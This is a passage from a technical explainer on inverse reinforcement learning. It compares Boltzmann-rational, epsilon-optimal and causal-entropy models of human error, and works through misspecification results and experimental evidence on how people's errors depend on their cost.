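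In the city and coast example, suppose the environment changes so that attempts to move to the coast fail nine times out of ten. A woman who already lives on the coast should stay there under L, and also under M if the 9 points are for arriving, because potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal, whatever the transition probabilities, as Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999. But if the 9 points are for trying, she should leave, because she loses 9 points once and can then collect 9 points a year for trying to come back. That advice is absurd, but even unlimited data from before the change could not have ruled out the reward for trying, because all three reward functions then implied the same choice probabilities under either noise model.

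Villin and colleagues observe the same demonstrator in several environments, because a part of the reward function that doesn't affect behaviour in one environment may affect it in another. They cite earlier work showing that two environments can be enough if they differ sufficiently. In one of their experiments, each decision problem had 20 states and 5 actions, and the learner saw 100 demonstrations. They then used the learned rewards to plan in 1,000 new environments and recorded the worst result. When all the demonstrations came from one environment, the worst loss averaged 0.18 points. Spreading them evenly over ten environments reduced it to 0.03.

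Their algorithm can also choose which environments to collect demonstrations in. This made little difference here, but it helped more when some of the ten environments were much more informative than others. Villin and colleagues prove an upper bound on the loss in a new environment. One term of the bound shrinks as demonstrations accumulate, while the other remains because some parts of the reward function matter in the new environment but had no effect on behaviour in any of the observed ones.

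The guarantee does not cover deterministic demonstrators because, as Villin and colleagues explain, the randomness in a demonstrator's choices makes the reward identifiable. A nearly deterministic demonstrator can approximate a perfect one, but the constants in the guarantee grow with β. For example, in the choice among A, B and C, the person picks C about once in 30,000 choices at β = 1 and about once in 550 million at β = 2. The observer would soon know that C is worse than B, but would need an enormous number of choices to measure how much worse.

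Randomness alone is not enough, though. An epsilon-optimal person can err as often as one likes without revealing any value gaps. To make the gaps identifiable in a single environment, her choice probabilities have to depend on them. (Villin and colleagues' demonstrators satisfy this condition with soft action values instead of Q*.)

An observer who can choose the tasks does not always need randomness either. Villin and colleagues cite a 2017 result by Amin, Jiang and Singh that such an observer can identify the expert's reward from her full policy in each task. The gambles between A and C work similarly, because the observer learns from the point at which the best action changes.

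### Whether the value gaps are real

The Boltzmann observer may find value gaps only because the formula assumes them. If rewards can take any values, the observer can fit every set of positive probabilities perfectly, as with the maximum-entropy model. A good fit is therefore no evidence that the person's chance of making an error depends on how much value the error loses.

Unlimited data from one environment can refute the epsilon-optimal model but not the Boltzmann-rational one. If a woman chooses B 26.9 per cent of the time and C 0.003 per cent, no error rate can explain her choices, because the epsilon-optimal model treats all errors in the same state as equally likely. This doesn't establish that she is Boltzmann-rational, however. She may often grab B by accident because it sits next to A on the shelf, in which case an observer using the Boltzmann model would attribute the effect of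 B's position to its value.

Removing A from the menu would help to distinguish these explanations. The Boltzmann-rational model predicts that the odds of B against C stay the same, at about 8,100 to 1, regardless of β. The epsilon-optimal model with ε = 0.3 predicts odds of only 2.3 to 1 in favour of whichever is better. If she took B because it was next to A, its lead over C should shrink once A is gone. The test assumes that the value she places on each of B and C doesn't depend on whether A is available.

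## Assuming one model when the other is true

An observer often can't take A off the menu to test a noise model, and so may assume the wrong one. Skalse and Abate describe this situation with two functions, f and g, each of which turns a reward function into a policy. The learner's noise model is f, and g is the process that actually produces the person's choices. If her true reward function is R*, the learner observes the policy g(R*) and settles on a reward function R′ for which its own model predicts the same policy:

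f(R′) = g(R*)

They call f robust to g if, for any R*, every R′ that solves this equation is equivalent to R*. "Equivalent" can mean that the two reward functions have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order. The definition also requires that f can produce every policy that g can, so that the equation always has a solution.

### The best actions survive

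Skalse and Abate prove that a learner that assumes the Boltzmann-rational model recovers the right optimal policies if the true process gives every action a positive probability and gives the best actions in each state the highest probability. The Boltzmann formula can reproduce any policy that gives every action a positive probability, so some reward function R′ makes it match the person's policy exactly. The formula always makes better actions more probable, so the most probable actions in this policy are the best ones under R′. By assumption, they are also the best ones under the true reward function R*. R′ and R* therefore have the same best actions in every state, and so the same optimal policies.

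Epsilon-optimal behaviour meets both conditions if ε is above zero but not too large. With reward function R1 (10, 9 and 0) and ε = 0.3, the person takes A 70 per cent of the time, so the Boltzmann learner correctly concludes that A is best. The limit on ε is lower when actions tie for best. If two of three actions are best and ε = 0.35, the person takes each of the best actions 32.5 per cent of the time and the bad one 35 per cent, so the learner wrongly concludes that the bad one is best. If every state has n actions, any ε below 1/n prevents this mistake.

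A learner that assumes perfect choice lacks this protection and would conclude here that A, B and C tie. Skalse and Abate prove that the perfect-choice model is not robust to any misspecification.

### Every error gets the same gap

A Boltzmann learner can recover the whole ranking of policies only if the person is Boltzmann-rational. It may be wrong about β, because that only rescales the inferred rewards, but Skalse and Abate show that it can tolerate no other mistake. Reward functions with the same ranking differ only in scale, apart from changes that do not affect choices, so the Boltzmann policy for one is also a Boltzmann policy for the other, with a different β.

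For the epsilon-optimal person, the learner with β = 1 infers a gap of log(0.7/0.15), or about 1.54, for both B and C, but the real gaps are 1 and 10. It would infer the same gaps if her reward function were R2, which swaps the values of B and C.

If A sells out, this learner is indifferent between B and C because it has inferred from the data that she values them equally. An epsilon-optimal observer would also have no basis for choosing, but it would still be uncertain about which she prefers and might query her.

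A gamble shows the harm this can do. Suppose the machine can get her either B for certain or a ticket that gives her A with probability 0.1 and C otherwise. The learner has inferred that C is as good as B, so it rates the ticket slightly above B. Under R1, however, the ticket is worth 1 and B is worth 9.

The same mistake can occur in longer tasks. Suppose the commuter is epsilon-optimal with ε = 0.1, and waiting for the next train at the junction takes 40 minutes longer than the bus. If the learner assumes β = 0.1 per minute and infers all the rewards from her choices, it concludes that the direct train is about 29 minutes worse than the train with a change, and that waiting is 22 minutes worse than the bus. It then estimates that a bus strike delays her by only 22/5 = 4.4 minutes on average, so it still recommends changing trains. The strike actually delays her by 8 minutes on average,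 and the direct train is only 6 minutes slower than her usual route, so she should now take the direct train.

### Why causal-entropy learners are different

A learner that assumes maximum causal entropy can even misidentify the best action. Skalse and Abate point out that a person who maximises causal entropy may take a suboptimal action with high probability, because the model gives her a bonus for keeping her options open. The most frequent action is therefore not always the best one under this model.

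Suppose a woman chooses between a small café that serves one dish and a large café that serves ten. She likes the ten dishes equally and slightly prefers them to the one at the small café. She is epsilon-optimal with ε = 0.3, so she goes to the large café 70 per cent of the time. A causal-entropy learner with β = 1 adds log 10, or 2.30 points, to the value of the large café because it offers ten choices. If all eleven dishes were equally good, the model would predict that she goes there ten times in eleven. She goes less often than that, so the learner infers that the small café's dish is 2.30 − log(0.7/0.3) = 1.46 points better than the others. A machine acting on this would take her to the wrong café. A Boltzmann learner that uses Q* adds nothing for the number of dishes and correctly infers that she prefers the large café.

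Skalse and Abate prove that a learner that assumes the person maximises causal entropy recovers the full ranking of policies only if the person does maximise it, whatever weight they put on the entropy. They found no intuitive description of when such a learner recovers only the optimal policies. For a single choice with no later consequences, the causal-entropy and Boltzmann models are the same, so the Boltzmann guarantee applies to both.

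### When no allowed reward function fits

These guarantees require unlimited data. If a learner sees an epsilon-optimal person only once in each of many states, and picks the reward function that makes her choices most probable, it will mistake an error for the best action in a fraction ε of the states.

The guarantees also require that at least one reward function the learner considers reproduce the person's policy exactly. Skalse and Abate extend their theorems to restricted sets of reward functions, such as weighted sums of a few features, but they keep this requirement, and a short list of features may not satisfy it.

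For example, suppose the person's true rates are 70, 15 and 15 per cent, and the learner considers only R1 and R4. R4 gives A, B and C the values 9, 10 and 8, so B is the best action under R4. The table shows the average log-likelihood per choice.

| Reward function | β fixed at 1 | β fitted to each reward function |
|---|---|---|
| R1 (10, 9, 0) | −1.96 | −0.98 |
| R4 (9, 10, 8) | −1.41 | −1.10 |

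With β fixed at 1, the learner favours R4, and more data only make it more certain. After twenty choices in the expected proportions, the odds for R4 are about 67,000 to 1. The three choices of C cause this, each adding 8 nats in favour of R4. Large errors are extremely rare in this model, so if she chooses C 15 per cent of the time, the model implies that C is worth nearly as much as the other actions.

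Fitting β to each reward function corrects the mistake here. The best β for R1 is about 0.13, which gives the poorly fitting probabilities of 47, 41 and 12 per cent found earlier. The best β for R4 is zero, so the learner can explain her choices with R4 only by assuming she chooses at random. R1 now fits better than R4, but after twenty choices the odds in its favour are only about 11 to 1.

This remedy does not always work. Suppose there is a fourth action, D, and the true values of A, B, C and D are 10, 9, 9 and 0. With ε = 0.3, the person takes A 70 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. The only other candidate reward function has values of 9, 10, 0 and 0, so it wrongly ranks B highest. Even when β is fitted separately to each candidate, the wrong one has the higher average log-likelihood (−1.24 compared with −1.26). It gives C and D much lower values than A, which helps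 to explain why she rarely takes them, and this outweighs its error about A and B. Under the true reward function, B and C are almost as good as A, so the Boltzmann model predicts that she will take them much more often than she does.

### An epsilon-optimal learner with a Boltzmann-rational person

Now suppose the person is Boltzmann-rational and the learner assumes the epsilon-optimal model. Skalse and Abate's definition of robustness does not cover this case, because the epsilon-optimal model can't produce most Boltzmann policies. But a simple argument shows that the learner still finds the best actions if each reward function it considers has one best action per state.

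The epsilon-optimal learner scores a reward function by counting how often the human takes the action that the reward function makes best. With unlimited data, the share of matches in each state equals the human's probability of taking that action. A Boltzmann-rational human takes the truly best action more often than any other, so no reward function can score higher than the true one, and any that has a different best action in a state the human keeps visiting must score lower.

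The argument doesn't require an exact fit, so it works for any list of candidates that includes the true reward function. If the person has reward function R1 and β = 1, and the candidates are again R1 and R4, her choices agree with R1 73.1 per cent of the time and with R4 26.9 per cent. If the learner assumes ε = 0.3, each choice adds an average of 0.71 nats in favour of R1. The learner can also be wrong about ε, as long as it assumes that the person does better than chance, because ε affects how much each agreement counts but not how many there are. The person doesn't have to be Boltzmann-rational either. Her best action in each state only has to be the most probable one, a condition that people who maximise causal entropy do not always meet.

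The argument fails when the candidates include ties. If the learner assumes ε = 0.01, errors are so rare in its model that a reward function under which A and B tie fits the same person much better than R1 does. A machine that then chose between A and B at random would lose half a point on average. With ε = 0.3, the learner would correctly prefer R1 and report a tie only if the gap between A and B were below about 0.2.

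The true reward function also has to be among the candidates. If it isn't, counting agreements can be a poor guide, because it ignores how much each error matters. A candidate that is wrong in one state where an error would be disastrous can outscore one that is wrong in two states where errors hardly matter.

The learner needs a lot of data to rank options of nearly equal value. If B is worth 9.99, she takes A only half a percentage point more often than B, and the learner needs to see over 100,000 choices to be reasonably sure which she takes more often. But if the learner mistook B for the better option, she would lose only 0.01 points per choice.

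As before, the learner can't tell R1 from R2. It would also estimate an error rate of 27 per cent and predict that she takes C 13 per cent of the time, though she almost never does.

### Experiments with the wrong β

The theorem that a wrong β does no harm depends on the learner being able to rescale the rewards to compensate. In practice, learners often have little data and a limited set of reward functions. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) tests how a wrong β affects reward learning under these conditions.

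Ghosal and colleagues simulated people moving around small grids in which the reward depended on the colours of the squares. The learner considered 1,000 possible reward functions and received either five demonstrations of a route, five choices between two routes, or five decisions about when to stop a robot. It interpreted this feedback using the person's true β, a default of β = 1, or a β fitted beforehand from five pieces of feedback on each of four reward functions it already knew. The researchers then measured how much reward the person would lose if a machine acted on the learner's average reward function.

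The fitted β worked about as well as the true one. The default of β = 1 was much worse for people who chose very noisily, for whom it was too high. Underestimating β did less harm than overestimating it, so Ghosal and colleagues recommend erring on the low side when there is no accurate estimate.

The probability of an error under the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. Under R1, for example, the probability of choosing C is about 12 per cent at β = 0.13 but 0.003 per cent at β = 1. A learner that assumes too high a β therefore treats a single slip as strong evidence against the true reward function. At very high values of β, it behaves like the observer who assumes perfect choice. Its posterior also concentrates on fewer reward functions, so the learner is more confident and more likely to be wrong.

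Ghosal and colleagues also claim that underestimating β is safe if the person never errs, because the true reward function has the highest likelihood at any β. Their proof leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, and the claim is false in general. Suppose a person who never errs has the reward function (10, 9, 9, 0) from the four-action example and always takes A. If the only other candidate is (9, 10, 0, 0), a learner with β = 1 finds the right one, because A has a probability of 58 per cent under the true reward function and 27 per cent under the other. With β = 0.1, these probabilities are 31 and 34 per cent, so the learner eventually becomes certain of the wrong reward function. The experiments show only that overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it in these grids.

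In further simulations, the simulated people had systematic biases. Some were short-sighted, some focused on the most intense moment of an experience, and some were too optimistic or too pessimistic. Their choices were Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, but based on distorted values. Fitting β improved the results for the first two biases, though they were often still much worse than those of a learner that knew the exact bias. Fitting β did not help with optimism, because the best β varied too much between reward functions and, when the bias was strong, no reward function in the Boltzmann model matched the behaviour well.

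The learner could also fail when the Boltzmann model fitted well. The model closely fitted the behaviour of extremely short-sighted people, with nearly the same β for every reward function. But many different reward functions fitted this behaviour about equally well, so the learner could not identify the right one.

The assumed β also affects which questions a learner should ask. Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations are the most informative feedback from people with a high β, while comparisons are more informative from people with a low β. A person demonstrating a route can go wrong in many ways, and many of her noisy choices reveal little about what she wants. For a comparison, the learner can pick two routes that help distinguish between the remaining reward functions. In one simulation, people were very noisy in demonstrations (β = 0.1) but reliable in comparisons (β = 10).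 A learner that assumed β = 1 for both chose poor questions and inferred their rewards much less accurately as a result.

A study of seven people supported fitting β. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions, using controls designed to make demonstrations difficult. For each reward function, the learner fitted β to the person's feedback on the other four. This improved inference from demonstrations, and helped especially when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to request. It made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The researchers told participants which reward function to pursue, whereas a learner normally has to estimate β without knowing what the person wants.

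Ghosal and colleagues did not simulate people who make errors at a constant rate regardless of how much reward they lose, so their results do not show how often fitting β would help with epsilon-optimal behaviour. In the worked examples, fitting β corrects the choice between R1 and R4 but fails with four actions.

### Small mistakes in the model

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the distance between two reward functions instead of asking only whether they are equivalent. They first remove differences that come only from potential shaping, redistribution or scale, then measure how far apart the results are. The distance is 0 if the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. For a single choice, one subtracts each reward function's average from its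 values, rescales each function so that its squared values add up to one, and takes half the straight-line distance between the two results.

When a Boltzmann learner observes the epsilon-optimal person with R1, it infers equal gaps for B and C. The distance from this inferred reward function to R1 is 0.46. R4 is closer to R1, at 0.30, because R4 places C below B, as R1 does. But R4 makes the wrong action best, unlike the inferred reward function. A learner can therefore be close to the true reward function by this measure and still recommend the wrong action, so measuring the distance does not replace checking whether the best actions are right.

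Skalse and Abate next prove that a small change in the observed policy can cause a large error in the inferred reward function under any continuous noise model, meaning one in which small changes to the rewards cause only small changes in the choice probabilities. The Boltzmann-rational and causal-entropy models are both continuous. If the differences in reward between a person's options are all tiny, she chooses almost at random, and would still do so if her preferences were reversed. A slight error in measuring her choice rates can then reverse the learner's conclusions about her preferences.

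This result concerns the worst case, so a learner won't necessarily misread someone who takes A 70 per cent of the time. But very large gaps between values cause a similar problem. With β = 1, a person who values A, B and C at 100, 50 and 0 almost never errs, and neither does someone who values them at 100, 0 and 50. A tiny error in the estimated frequencies of B and C would be enough to make a learner mistake one person for the other.

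The epsilon-optimal model is not continuous. Its probabilities jump when the best action changes, because it ignores the scale of the rewards. Skalse and Abate prove that a continuous model that ignores scale must predict the same policy for every reward function. In such a model, shrinking the rewards towards zero never changes the policy, and the policy can't jump at zero, so it must already be the policy for the all-zero reward function. A noise model that ignores scale must therefore jump somewhere for a person's behaviour to give any information about what they want.

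A wrong discount factor can also lead to large errors, even if it is very close to the right one. In the city and coast example, the woman gets one point for each year she begins on the coast, and the discount factor is 0.9. Potential shaping with Φ = −1,000 for the coast produces a reward function that gives her 101 points for each year she stays there and 1,001 points for leaving, and takes away 900 for moving there. This reward function implies exactly the same choices as the original, so she should still live on the coast. If the discount factor is 0.89 instead, staying on the coast forever is worth only about 918 points, less than the 1,001 she gets for leaving, so she should leave and remain in the city.

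Skalse and Abate prove that no noise model unaffected by potential shaping is robust to a wrong discount factor, except in environments where actions don't influence what happens next. They also prove that no model unaffected by redistribution is robust to any mistake, however small, about the probabilities of outcomes. These results apply to both the Boltzmann-rational and the epsilon-optimal model, so they give no reason to prefer one over the other.

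They are also less damaging than they sound if the machine only has to act in the same environment. Suppose it uses a discount factor of 0.9 both to infer the rewards and to plan, when the woman's is really 0.89. The actions it considers best are still the ones she takes most often, so the two mistakes cancel out. They no longer cancel out if someone corrects the discount factor but keeps the old rewards. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the set of reward functions might help, for example by ruling out the strange one that gives 1,001 points for leaving the coast. But the restricted set must still contain the true reward function, which is hard to ensure because the learner doesn't yet know what that function is.

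## Whether people's errors fall with their cost

The harm from a wrong noise model depends on how people err. The simplest test offers someone two options at a time, varies the value gap between them, and records how often she takes the worse one. If she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, her error rate is 48 per cent at a gap of 0.1, 27 per cent at 1, 4.7 per cent at 3 and about one in 22,000 at 10. If she is epsilon-optimal, her error rate is the same at every gap. Her error rate might also fall at first and then level off, which neither model allows. The experimenter needs many choices with large gaps to find out whether it levels off. If she makes no errors in 300 such choices, her true error rate could still be as high as 1 per cent.

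Most of the relevant experiments had other aims, such as comparing theories of risk, so they answer the question only indirectly.

### Choices between gambles

When experimenters offer people the same pair of gambles twice within a short time, it is not uncommon for 15 to 30 per cent of the choices to change. If a person's preference is strict and stable, a change means that one of her two choices was an error, even if the experimenter does not know which gamble she prefers. If she errs at a constant rate ε, independently each time, she will change her choice on a share 2ε(1 − ε) of the pairs. Changes on 15 to 30 per cent of pairs therefore correspond to error rates of about 8 to 18 per cent. If the error rate is constant, changes should be equally common on every pair, whereas in the Boltzmann-rational model they should be most common when she values the two gambles almost equally.

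In 1994, two teams of economists used different models of error to compare theories of how people value gambles. In *The Predictive Utility of Generalized Expected Utility Theories*, Harless and Camerer (1994) analysed 23 data sets on the assumption that everyone picks the gamble they like less at the same rate on every question. With two options, this is the epsilon-optimal model. John Hey and Chris Orme assumed instead that people misjudge the difference in value by a random, normally distributed amount, which gives almost the same choice probabilities as the Boltzmann formula when there are two options.

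Carbone and Hey (1999), in *Which Error Story is Best?*, tried both assumptions on Hey and Orme's data. Eighty people had answered the same 100 questions twice, several days apart. On each question they could choose one of two gambles or say they were indifferent, and they knew that one question would be played for real money. Carbone and Hey combined each noise model with nine theories of how people value gambles, the simplest being that people care only about expected winnings. They fitted all 18 combinations to each person separately and penalised those with more parameters.

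The constant-error likelihood has the same plateaus as in Bayesian inference, so it was fitted by random search, which does not always find the best fit.

Which noise model fits better depends on what one assumes about preferences. For the two sessions combined, the best of the 18 combinations had constant errors for 49 people and white noise for 31. The combination that was best for the most people, 25, paired constant errors with a theory in which people distort probabilities according to how the prizes rank. But when Carbone and Hey held the theory of preferences fixed, white noise fitted more people under seven of the nine theories. Under expected utility, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, white noise fitted 46 people better and constant errors 34. Under the theory that people care only about expected winnings, white noise fitted 28 better and constant errors 52.

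The two noise models also suited different people. For each person, Carbone and Hey tested whether the nine white-noise combinations ranked above or below the nine constant-error ones more consistently than chance would explain. White noise ranked higher for 32 people and constant error for 21, while the test was inconclusive for 27. They conclude that looking for one noise model that is best for everybody would be seriously misleading. The test probably overstates how clearly people divide, because it treats the nine fits as independent even though they all use the same answers and many of the theories are closely related.

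The comparison is also biased towards constant errors for people who often said they were indifferent. Each question had three possible answers, and the constant-error formula gives the full error rate ε to each of the two wrong ones, so the three probabilities add up to 1 + ε, rather than to 1 as in the white-noise model. If half of someone's errors were statements of indifference, dividing ε equally between the two wrong answers would lower the constant-error model's log-likelihood by 0.69 nats per error, or about 10 nats for 15 errors. There is no such bias for people who never said they were indifferent.

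A few careless answers could also make someone look as if she errs at a constant rate. Suppose she once takes the worse gamble when the value gap is five times the typical size of her misjudgements. The white-noise model gives this choice a probability of about 3 in 10 million, which lowers the model's log-likelihood by 15 nats. A constant-error model with an error rate of 15 per cent loses only 1.9 nats. The white-noise model can reduce its loss only by assuming more noise on all the other questions, where it may then fit worse. A single mistake of this kind can therefore determine which model fits better, even if almost all of her errors are on gambles that are nearly equal in value.

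Carbone and Hey doubt that error rates are constant. They write that numerous experiments clearly show more errors on some kinds of question than on others, and that one could argue that people would err less if the payoffs were larger. They discuss one explanation for a constant rate, from a 1980 paper by Steven Shugan on how much effort thinking takes. In his theory, people keep comparing two options until the chance of a mistake falls below some acceptable level, so hard choices take longer but the error rate stays the same. Carbone and Hey object that a person can't know how many comparisons she needs unless she already knows how much the options differ, in which case she knows which is better.

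She could avoid this circularity by stopping as soon as she feels, say, 95 per cent sure. If she judges her confidence correctly, she is then wrong in 5 per cent of her choices overall, but the rate varies from choice to choice. When two options are almost equal, chance decides which first seems better by a convincing margin, so she picks the worse one nearly half the time. With this stopping rule, Shugan's theory predicts that her errors become rarer as the gap between the options grows.

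People's choices may instead vary because their tastes do. Someone may feel more cautious at one moment than at the next, and choose correctly each time given her taste at that moment. Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden (2002), in *A microeconometric test of alternative stochastic theories of risky choice*, call this the random preference model, and compare it with white noise and constant errors in two samples of 46 people. Someone with random preferences often changes her mind about the same pair of gambles, but never takes a 49 per cent chance of £10 over a 50 per cent chance of £10, because no taste for money or risk could justify it.

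The difference in expected winnings here is only 10 pence, so a Boltzmann-rational model with enough noise to explain how often people change their minds about other gambles would predict that they choose almost at random. In experiments, people choose the worse gamble in such pairs much less often than a white-noise model predicts. The error rate can't depend only on the value gap, because some small gaps are easy to see.

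### Games of coordination

In a coordination game, players do best when their choices match. Mäs and Nax (2016), in *A behavioral study of "noise" in coordination games*, studied such games in a laboratory, with players connected in networks. They found that 96 per cent of decisions were "myopic best responses", meaning that the player chose the option that paid most in the current round, ignoring its effect on later rounds. Players deviated from the best response less often when doing so cost them more.

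This evidence is more direct than the gambling data, because Mäs and Nax could use the game's payoffs to calculate the cost of a deviation without first estimating each player's attitude to risk. It contradicts a constant error rate. They also found that some players deviated more often than others, so a single β for everyone would be wrong too.

But some of the deviations may not have been errors. They varied with the payoffs that players had received, in a pattern that Mäs and Nax relate to trial and error. A player might also give up some money now to lead her neighbours towards an arrangement that pays everyone more later. Deliberate deviations of either kind would also become rarer as their cost rises.

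*An Experimental Study of Costly Coordination* studies the question with a game in which each player chooses a level of effort. In the standard two-player version, each player receives the lower of the two efforts minus c times her own. If c is between 0 and 1 and both players choose the same effort, whatever its level, neither gains by changing hers alone. A theory without errors therefore doesn't predict that effort depends on c.

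If people make costlier errors less often, their effort should depend on c, the cost of a unit of effort. If c is 0.25, choosing one unit more than the partner wastes 0.25, and choosing one unit less loses 0.75. People will therefore err upwards more often than downwards, which gives their partners a reason to raise their own effort. If c is 0.75, the losses are reversed and effort should drift down. A constant error rate does not have this effect. Suppose everybody has settled on one level and departs from it 10 per cent of the time. An extra unit of effort then earns something at most 10 per cent of the time, and one unit less loses something at least 90 per cent of the time, so staying at that level is best for any c between 0.1 and 0.9.

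In the experiment, players reduced their effort when it became more expensive, and their average behaviour in the final rounds was consistent with a one-parameter noise model. This supports graded errors, but less directly than Mäs and Nax's result, because beliefs could produce the same effect. At the start, no player knows what her partner will do, so effort is riskier when c is high. Players might therefore begin with less effort and stay at that level, even if their error rate is constant.

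More recent work suggests that the same game can produce more noise in one setting than in another. In *Coordination with Cognitive Noise*, Frydman and Nunnari (2025) varied the range of payoffs from which they drew the games. In their theory, people have limited mental resources and focus them on the payoffs they expect, so they tell payoffs apart more precisely when the range is narrow. As predicted, players coordinated more often when the range was narrower. Frydman and Nunnari attribute nearly half of the variability in behaviour to this cognitive noise.

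If they are right, β depends on the other choices a person has been facing. A one-point gap might be obvious to someone who has seen only values between 8 and 10, but hard to notice for someone who has seen values between 0 and 100. A learner that estimates β in one setting and applies it in another could then make the mistakes that a wrong β causes, even though the person has not changed.

### A game with a known best answer

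The experimenter can calculate the best choice exactly if the task has a clear goal and depends only on evidence that the experimenter has also seen. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) describes a game of this kind with four buttons. One button turns red 90 per cent of the time when pressed, and the others 50 per cent of the time. A player has between 2 and 15 rounds to try buttons, some of which may be temporarily unavailable, and then has to name the one that favours red. Forty-six people completed 100 games each and named the correct button in about 61 per cent of them, while the best possible strategy is correct 67.8 per cent of the time.

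Guiomar and colleagues describe how players turn beliefs into choices with an exponential formula like that of the Boltzmann-rational model, which they take from earlier work on probabilistic choice. Their exponent, however, contains the logarithm of the probability that a button is the right one. The Boltzmann-rational model uses the action value, which in this game would be the probability itself, since that is the player's chance of winning.

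The difference matters when the player is almost certain. Suppose she has pressed only button A. The probability that A is the right button is 66 per cent after three reds in a row and 92 per cent after six. Under the logarithmic rule, with perfect memory and a sharpness of 1, she names A at exactly these rates, and her errors vanish as she approaches certainty. A Boltzmann-rational player who names A 66 per cent of the time after three reds has a β of about 3.2. She names A 86 per cent of the time after six reds, and would still be wrong 11 per cent of the time if she knew the answer for sure. No gap in this game can exceed 1, so her error rate levels off well above zero even though the model has no built-in floor.

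People also misremember. In Guiomar and colleagues' model, a player can give older evidence too little or too much weight. If she has forgotten several early reds from A, naming B may seem almost as good to her, while the experimenter, who has the full record, counts it as a large error. A few such lapses would look like errors that are equally likely whatever their size. To distinguish them from slips of the hand, the experimenter has to model what the player believes as well as how she chooses.

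### Similar routes

The user study in *LESS is More* tests whether near-copies of one option draw people away from the others, as the Boltzmann-rational model predicts. Participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, saw a grid with an obstacle in the middle and were asked to choose a route to a goal. One group could pass the obstacle on the left or right by routes of equal length. The other group had two more routes of the same length on the right. Both groups could also choose a longer route through the obstacle.

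With one route on each side, 47.5 per cent of people went left. This share measures how much they like the left route compared with the right one, whatever their reasons. The Boltzmann-rational model predicts that with three routes on the right, the share will fall to 23 per cent. The researchers' own model, LESS, divides the exponential of each route's reward by a measure of how many similar routes there are. It therefore counts the three routes on the right as one, and its prediction stays at 47.5 per cent. The actual share was 41 per cent.

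This differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS prediction. The researchers' test treats 47.5 per cent as exact, although that figure comes from only 40 people. Allowing for chance in that group too raises the p-value for the Boltzmann model from just over 0.01 to about 0.08. The study suggests that people group similar routes together, as one would expect, but it is too small to show this firmly. LESS also predicts that people choose evenly among the three routes on the right, but they somewhat preferred one of them.

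If all four short routes are equally good, the epsilon-optimal model does no better, since it predicts that only a quarter of the people who avoid the obstacle go left.

The study doesn't test whether errors fall with their cost, because it compares only choices among good routes. The route through the obstacle was an attention test, and the researchers excluded the three people out of 80 who failed it. This was reasonable for their purpose, but discarding people who make obvious mistakes leaves data with fewer large errors than people really make, which makes the epsilon-optimal model look worse than it should. Ziebart and colleagues may have introduced the same bias when they discarded noisy taxi trips.

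### When the experimenter has the wrong values

All of these tests except the count of changed choices require knowing what the person wants. Carbone and Hey acknowledge that they could be sure their noise model was right only if they were also sure they had identified people's true preferences. They didn't know these preferences, so they had to estimate both together.

If an experimenter assumes the wrong values, people who never err can look Boltzmann-rational. Suppose five cautious people choose between £10 for certain and a 50 per cent chance of a prize. They always take the gamble if the prize is above £22, £24, £26, £28 and £30 respectively, and otherwise always refuse it. The experimenter offers each of them every odd-numbered prize from £9 to £31 and assumes that they care only about expected winnings, so they should gamble whenever the prize is above £20. By that standard, half of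 their choices are errors when the wrong option reduces expected winnings by 50p, and the share falls steadily to zero when it reduces them by £5.50.

With a prize of £21, the gamble is worth 50 pence more than the certain £10, and all five people seem to make an error by refusing it. With a prize of £19, it is worth 50 pence less, and all five correctly refuse. The apparent error rate is therefore 50 per cent at a gap of 50 pence, and it falls by ten percentage points for every extra pound until it reaches zero at £5.50. This pattern looks very much like the Boltzmann-rational model, although nobody made a mistake.

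The wrong values can also make the error rate appear to have a floor. If a sixth person dislikes gambling so much that she always takes the £10, the experimenter will count her choice as an error at every prize above £20. The experimenter could detect both false patterns by offering the same gambles again, because none of the six people would change their choices. This check is impossible when people make each choice only once, as in the study of routes.

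Experimenters often try to avoid the problem by telling people what to aim for. Ghosal and colleagues did this in their study of seven people, and the players in Guiomar and colleagues' game had to find one particular button. Instructions help, but people may still have aims of their own, such as finishing quickly. *LESS is More* measured the preference for left or right in a separate group because people might like to pass close to an obstacle, or far from it, even though the instructions mentioned only the length of the route and avoiding the obstacle.

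### Predicting choices and recovering rewards

A noise model that predicts choices well isn't always the best for inferring what people want. For example, the Boltzmann-rational and epsilon-optimal models both predicted that the person would choose A again, but only the Boltzmann-rational model indicated what to give her if A sold out.

Testing directly whether a noise model recovers rewards requires knowing the true reward function, which is easy only with simulated people. In another experiment in *LESS is More*, simulated people moved around a grid with two objects, and the learner had to work out whether they wanted to stay near each object or away from it. Some followed the Boltzmann model, and others followed LESS. The researchers tested eight reward functions with 150 sets of demonstrations each. On average, the learner gave the true reward function a higher probability when it assumed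 the model that had produced the demonstrations.

This wasn't so for every reward function. In one case the person wanted to avoid both objects, but two of the demonstrations went fairly close to the lower one. The learner that assumed LESS gave these two enough weight that it remained uncertain whether the person minded the lower object. The Boltzmann learner gave them almost no weight, because many other possible routes had similar features, and it assigned a high probability to the right answer. The researchers point out that this was luck. If the misleading demonstrations had been the ones with unusual features, the Boltzmann learner would have assigned an equally high probability to the wrong answer.

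Cundy and Filan checked inferences about real people using records of Wikispeedia, a game in which players try to get from one Wikipedia article to another by following links. Because the game assigns the target article, the researchers could hide it from the learner and test whether the learner inferred it.

Cundy and Filan's learner assumes that people plan with familiar routines instead of considering every step. In their main example, a taxi driver knows the way to his workplace, which is next to the passenger's destination, so he drives to work first and then doubles back. He will take the same detour next time, so it is not a random slip. A standard Boltzmann learner might infer that he likes the road past his workplace. In Cundy and Filan's model, the simulated driver chooses between whole routines as well as single steps, still with a Boltzmann formula. The learner adds up the probabilities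 of all the combinations of routines and steps that could have produced the observed route.

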